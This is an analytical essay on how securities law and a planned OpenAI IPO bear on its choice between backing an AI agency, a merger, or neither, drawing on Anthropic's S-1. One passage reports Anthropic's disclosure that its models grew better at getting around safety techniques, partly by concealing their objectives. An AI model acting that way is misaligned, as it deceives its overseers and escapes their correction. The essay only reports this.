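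The law also limits what a company can say before it files publicly. It can issue a bare notice like the one Anthropic (2026) published on 1 June, in which the company said it had submitted a draft and had not yet set the price or number of shares. It generally cannot promote the shares to the public, and regulators interpret promotion broadly. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders days before the company's IPO, and Google had to reprint it in its prospectus.

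A company can still discuss AI policy under these limits. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) pointed out that, days after its own confidential filing, Anthropic suggested a worldwide slowdown on the condition that its peers agreed and someone could enforce it. OpenAI could also announce its choice before the IPO, as long as it did not use the announcement to sell shares.

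OpenAI must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of meetings in which executives present the company to investors. It can privately gauge large funds' interest before then. It must also publish its earlier drafts, the first of which dates from June, four months before Altman's talk. Readers will be able to check whether OpenAI described its future differently after the talk.

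Once listed, OpenAI would have to report certain events, such as a signed merger agreement, within four business days. A decision to support an agency is not one of those events, so OpenAI could keep it private at least until its next regular report, and perhaps longer if it judged the effect on the business too small to mention. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it made a statement misleading. The law therefore gives investors more protection against omissions in the S-1 than against silence later.

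### Listing before or after the choice

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and began trading 24 days later. The dates below are invented but have the same interval.

| Step | Spring listing | Autumn listing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes its S-1 | 22 March 2027 | 25 October 2027 |
| Earliest start of the roadshow | 6 April | 9 November |
| First day of trading | 15 April | 18 November |
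| Altman's deadline, around mid-October 2027 | Six months after trading starts | Shortly before the S-1 |

OpenAI could describe its choice in the S-1 in autumn, but in spring it could say only that the choice was still open, or not mention it.

To see who would bear the cost, suppose investors think OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion if it backs neither an agency nor a merger, and $1 trillion if it backs an agency. OpenAI sells 5% of its shares and does choose the agency:

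| What the buyers know | What they pay | What the shares are worth after the choice | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has chosen the agency | $50 billion | $50 billion | None |
| The choice is open, and they think an agency is 40% likely | $57.5 billion | $50 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Nothing, so they assume there will be no agency | $62.5 billion | $50 billion | $12.5 billion |

If buyers know about the choice, the existing owners, including the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and employees, bear the cost, because OpenAI receives $12.5 billion less for the same shares. Buyers who know only that the choice is still open are making a fair bet, and would gain $5 billion if OpenAI backed neither path. Buyers who know nothing take a risk that the share price doesn't compensate them for, and they would have the strongest grounds for a lawsuit.

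A spring listing would also complicate employees' share sales. Companies usually stop insiders from selling for about 180 days after an IPO. For a listing on 15 April, that period would end on 12 October 2027, almost exactly when Altman's year runs out. Anyone who knew about an important unannounced choice could not legally trade on it, so OpenAI would have to announce the choice or keep those people from selling.

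### How Anthropic described its risks

Anthropic's S-1 is the nearest guide to what OpenAI might write. Its risk section fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The section is about 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

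Some of the warnings are very unusual for a share sale. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It warned of harm from a serious accident at another lab as well.

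But long warnings don't commit a company to act on them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. By his reading, the company will accept independent evaluators on its own but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, since the company wrote that it would lose to rivals without it.

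None of this put investors off. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares, priced at $83, closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026)).

OpenAI can take some comfort from this, though warning about what might go wrong is easier than announcing a choice that would limit the business. Anthropic's draft bill is a closer comparison. When Anthropic sold its shares, the press had already reported that the company was asking Congress to let the government block dangerous models. The bill evidently didn't deter investors, who may have thought that Congress was unlikely to pass it or that it would rarely apply.

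### An agency and the share price

An agency could delay the product that investors are paying for. If one disappointing model can stall OpenAI's revenue growth for two months, as The Wall Street Journal's account suggests, a halt on all new models could stall it for longer. OpenAI could still sell its existing models, and if the halt covered every lab, customers would have no better model to switch to. The risk to shareholders would be greatest if the order stopped only OpenAI.

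Endorsing a global regulator would probably have little effect on OpenAI's share price at first. Investors know that the US government opposes such a regulator and that setting one up would take years, so the endorsement would barely change their forecasts. A voluntary commitment to obey an outside order would change them more, since it could apply much sooner.

OpenAI would then have to explain in its S-1 who could order a halt and what it would still owe its suppliers during one. It would also have to say how it would use the IPO money, which would be difficult if it planned to buy chips for training runs that an agency might forbid. An agency could also help shareholders by making a catastrophe less likely, and if Anthropic's warning is right, no insurer could fully compensate them for one.

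### A merger and the terms of the listing

Anthropic's IPO has changed what a merger would involve by giving one of the likely partners a market price. If the two companies merged at valuations of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and $1.75 trillion for Anthropic, OpenAI's owners would get about 42% of the merged company. On 4 December, Anthropic's shares were 45% above their IPO price, according to Forlini, and at that price OpenAI's owners would get less than 37%. A public price makes it harder for either side to insist that it is worth half, but it currently puts OpenAI in the weaker position.

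OpenAI might therefore want to list before merging, hoping the market would value it more highly than its private investors do. If it merged first, it might not need an IPO, because Anthropic could pay OpenAI's owners in Anthropic shares, which they could eventually sell on the stock exchange.

Holding secret talks during an IPO would be legally risky. In a 1988 case about a company that had denied being in merger talks while they were under way, the Supreme Court refused to treat the talks as unimportant just because the two sides had not yet agreed on a price. OpenAI would probably have to disclose serious talks in its S-1 or postpone the IPO until the talks ended.

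A joint research institution would allow the listing to go ahead. Investors would want to know who owned the institution's discoveries and what OpenAI would pay to use them. OpenAI's shares would presumably sell for less if its rivals partly owned its best research.

### Neither, as investors would see it

If OpenAI backed neither, it could describe itself in its S-1 in familiar terms, as a fast-growing company in a competitive market with some unusual risks. Anthropic has already shown that investors will accept that description. OpenAI would not have to explain a treaty or a deal with its rivals.

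OpenAI would still have to explain its 30 November proposal for shared limits on capability. Investors could reasonably ask whether it would stop at a limit if other labs did not. OpenAI could say that the limits might affect future products, which would be true but uninformative.

The race would then become part of OpenAI's pitch to investors. If it followed Anthropic, it would tell them that it must achieve recursive self-improvement or fall behind. It would not describe the single-company option, because competition authorities could use that against it. But shareholders would still profit from each step towards dominance, whether or not anyone had planned it.

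### Would public shareholders make restraint harder?

The best evidence that they would is Brockman's 3 December memo to staff. According to Constantin, Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's most important measure, meaning money counts for more if it arrives sooner. Brockman explained that OpenAI was going to become a public company and would face "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". He told staff to plan around six months instead of two years. Altman's deadline was then about ten months away, and an agency or a merger would take far longer.

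The memo seems to be about products, not safety policy, and Brockman said OpenAI would continue long-term projects such as drug development. Still, a pause would reduce near-term revenue, which staff are now supposed to put first. Preparing to list has already changed OpenAI's priorities.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, which announced the delay to its next model eleven days after its shares began trading. Four days later, the shares were still well above their first-day close. This is only one case, and Anthropic had just released a model that set a record on a broad measure of AI capability, so a delay was less risky for it. Investors might react differently to a six-month delay at a company that is behind its competitors.

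Private investors can also weaken a lab's restraint. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, argues that Anthropic loosened its safety commitments as its valuation rose. In February 2026, nine months before it listed, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its safety policy and raised $30 billion. This shows that a lab can abandon a promise to pause while it has no public shareholders, though the timing does not prove that money was the cause.

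A listing could even help OpenAI pause. Public shareholders can sell their shares, but they cannot demand that the company return the money from the IPO. If OpenAI raised as much as Anthropic did, it could survive a long pause more easily than a private company that had to keep persuading investors to fund it. Large pension funds, which own shares in many labs and in most of the wider economy, also have good reason to prefer that no lab takes a catastrophic risk, though they would have to act on that preference.

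A listing would probably make it harder for OpenAI to pause alone for long, because a falling share price would reduce employees' wealth and make raising more money more expensive. It should matter less for a short pause, or for a halt that applied to every lab.

### Do public benefit status and Foundation control protect restraint?

According to Ma, Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He thinks the company's structure exists for this purpose.

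Legally, he is mostly right. The Foundation has power over the board, safety decisions must be based only on the mission, and Delaware courts generally defer to directors of a public benefit corporation who are well informed and have no personal interest in the decision.

A listing would, however, make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit. Under Delaware law, shareholders in an unlisted company need at least 2% of its shares to bring such a suit, a stake that would cost $25 billion at OpenAI's target valuation. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. Investors could sue because they thought OpenAI was too cautious, and shareholders who cared about the mission could sue because they thought it was reckless, but either suit would be hard to win.

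The structure allows restraint but doesn't require it, and the Foundation has a financial reason to want a high share price because its stake in the company pays for its charitable work. If it still owned 26%, that stake would be worth $325 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's safeguard has a different weakness. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust meant to protect its mission. Nobody at OpenAI has comparable power over the Foundation, though the company and the Foundation share some board members.

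Investors may pay less for OpenAI's shares because of all this. Before Anthropic's IPO, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to value its shares at a discount. PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, treated Anthropic's unresolved governance questions as a risk to its share price and described OpenAI's structure as more complicated. A discount would be the cost of a real safeguard, but the Foundation cannot make anyone buy the next shares OpenAI issues.

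OpenAI could strengthen the safeguard by stating in its S-1 when it would stop training without being ordered to, and whose orders to stop it would obey. Google did something similar on a smaller scale in 2004, when its founders warned investors that they would sacrifice short-term results for long-term value. Shareholders who bought after such a warning would have little reason to complain if OpenAI acted on it.

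The warning could be specific only if OpenAI chose its path before filing publicly, which it can probably afford to do. If it raised no more money and kept burning cash at this year's pace, it would still have about $80 billion in mid-October 2027.
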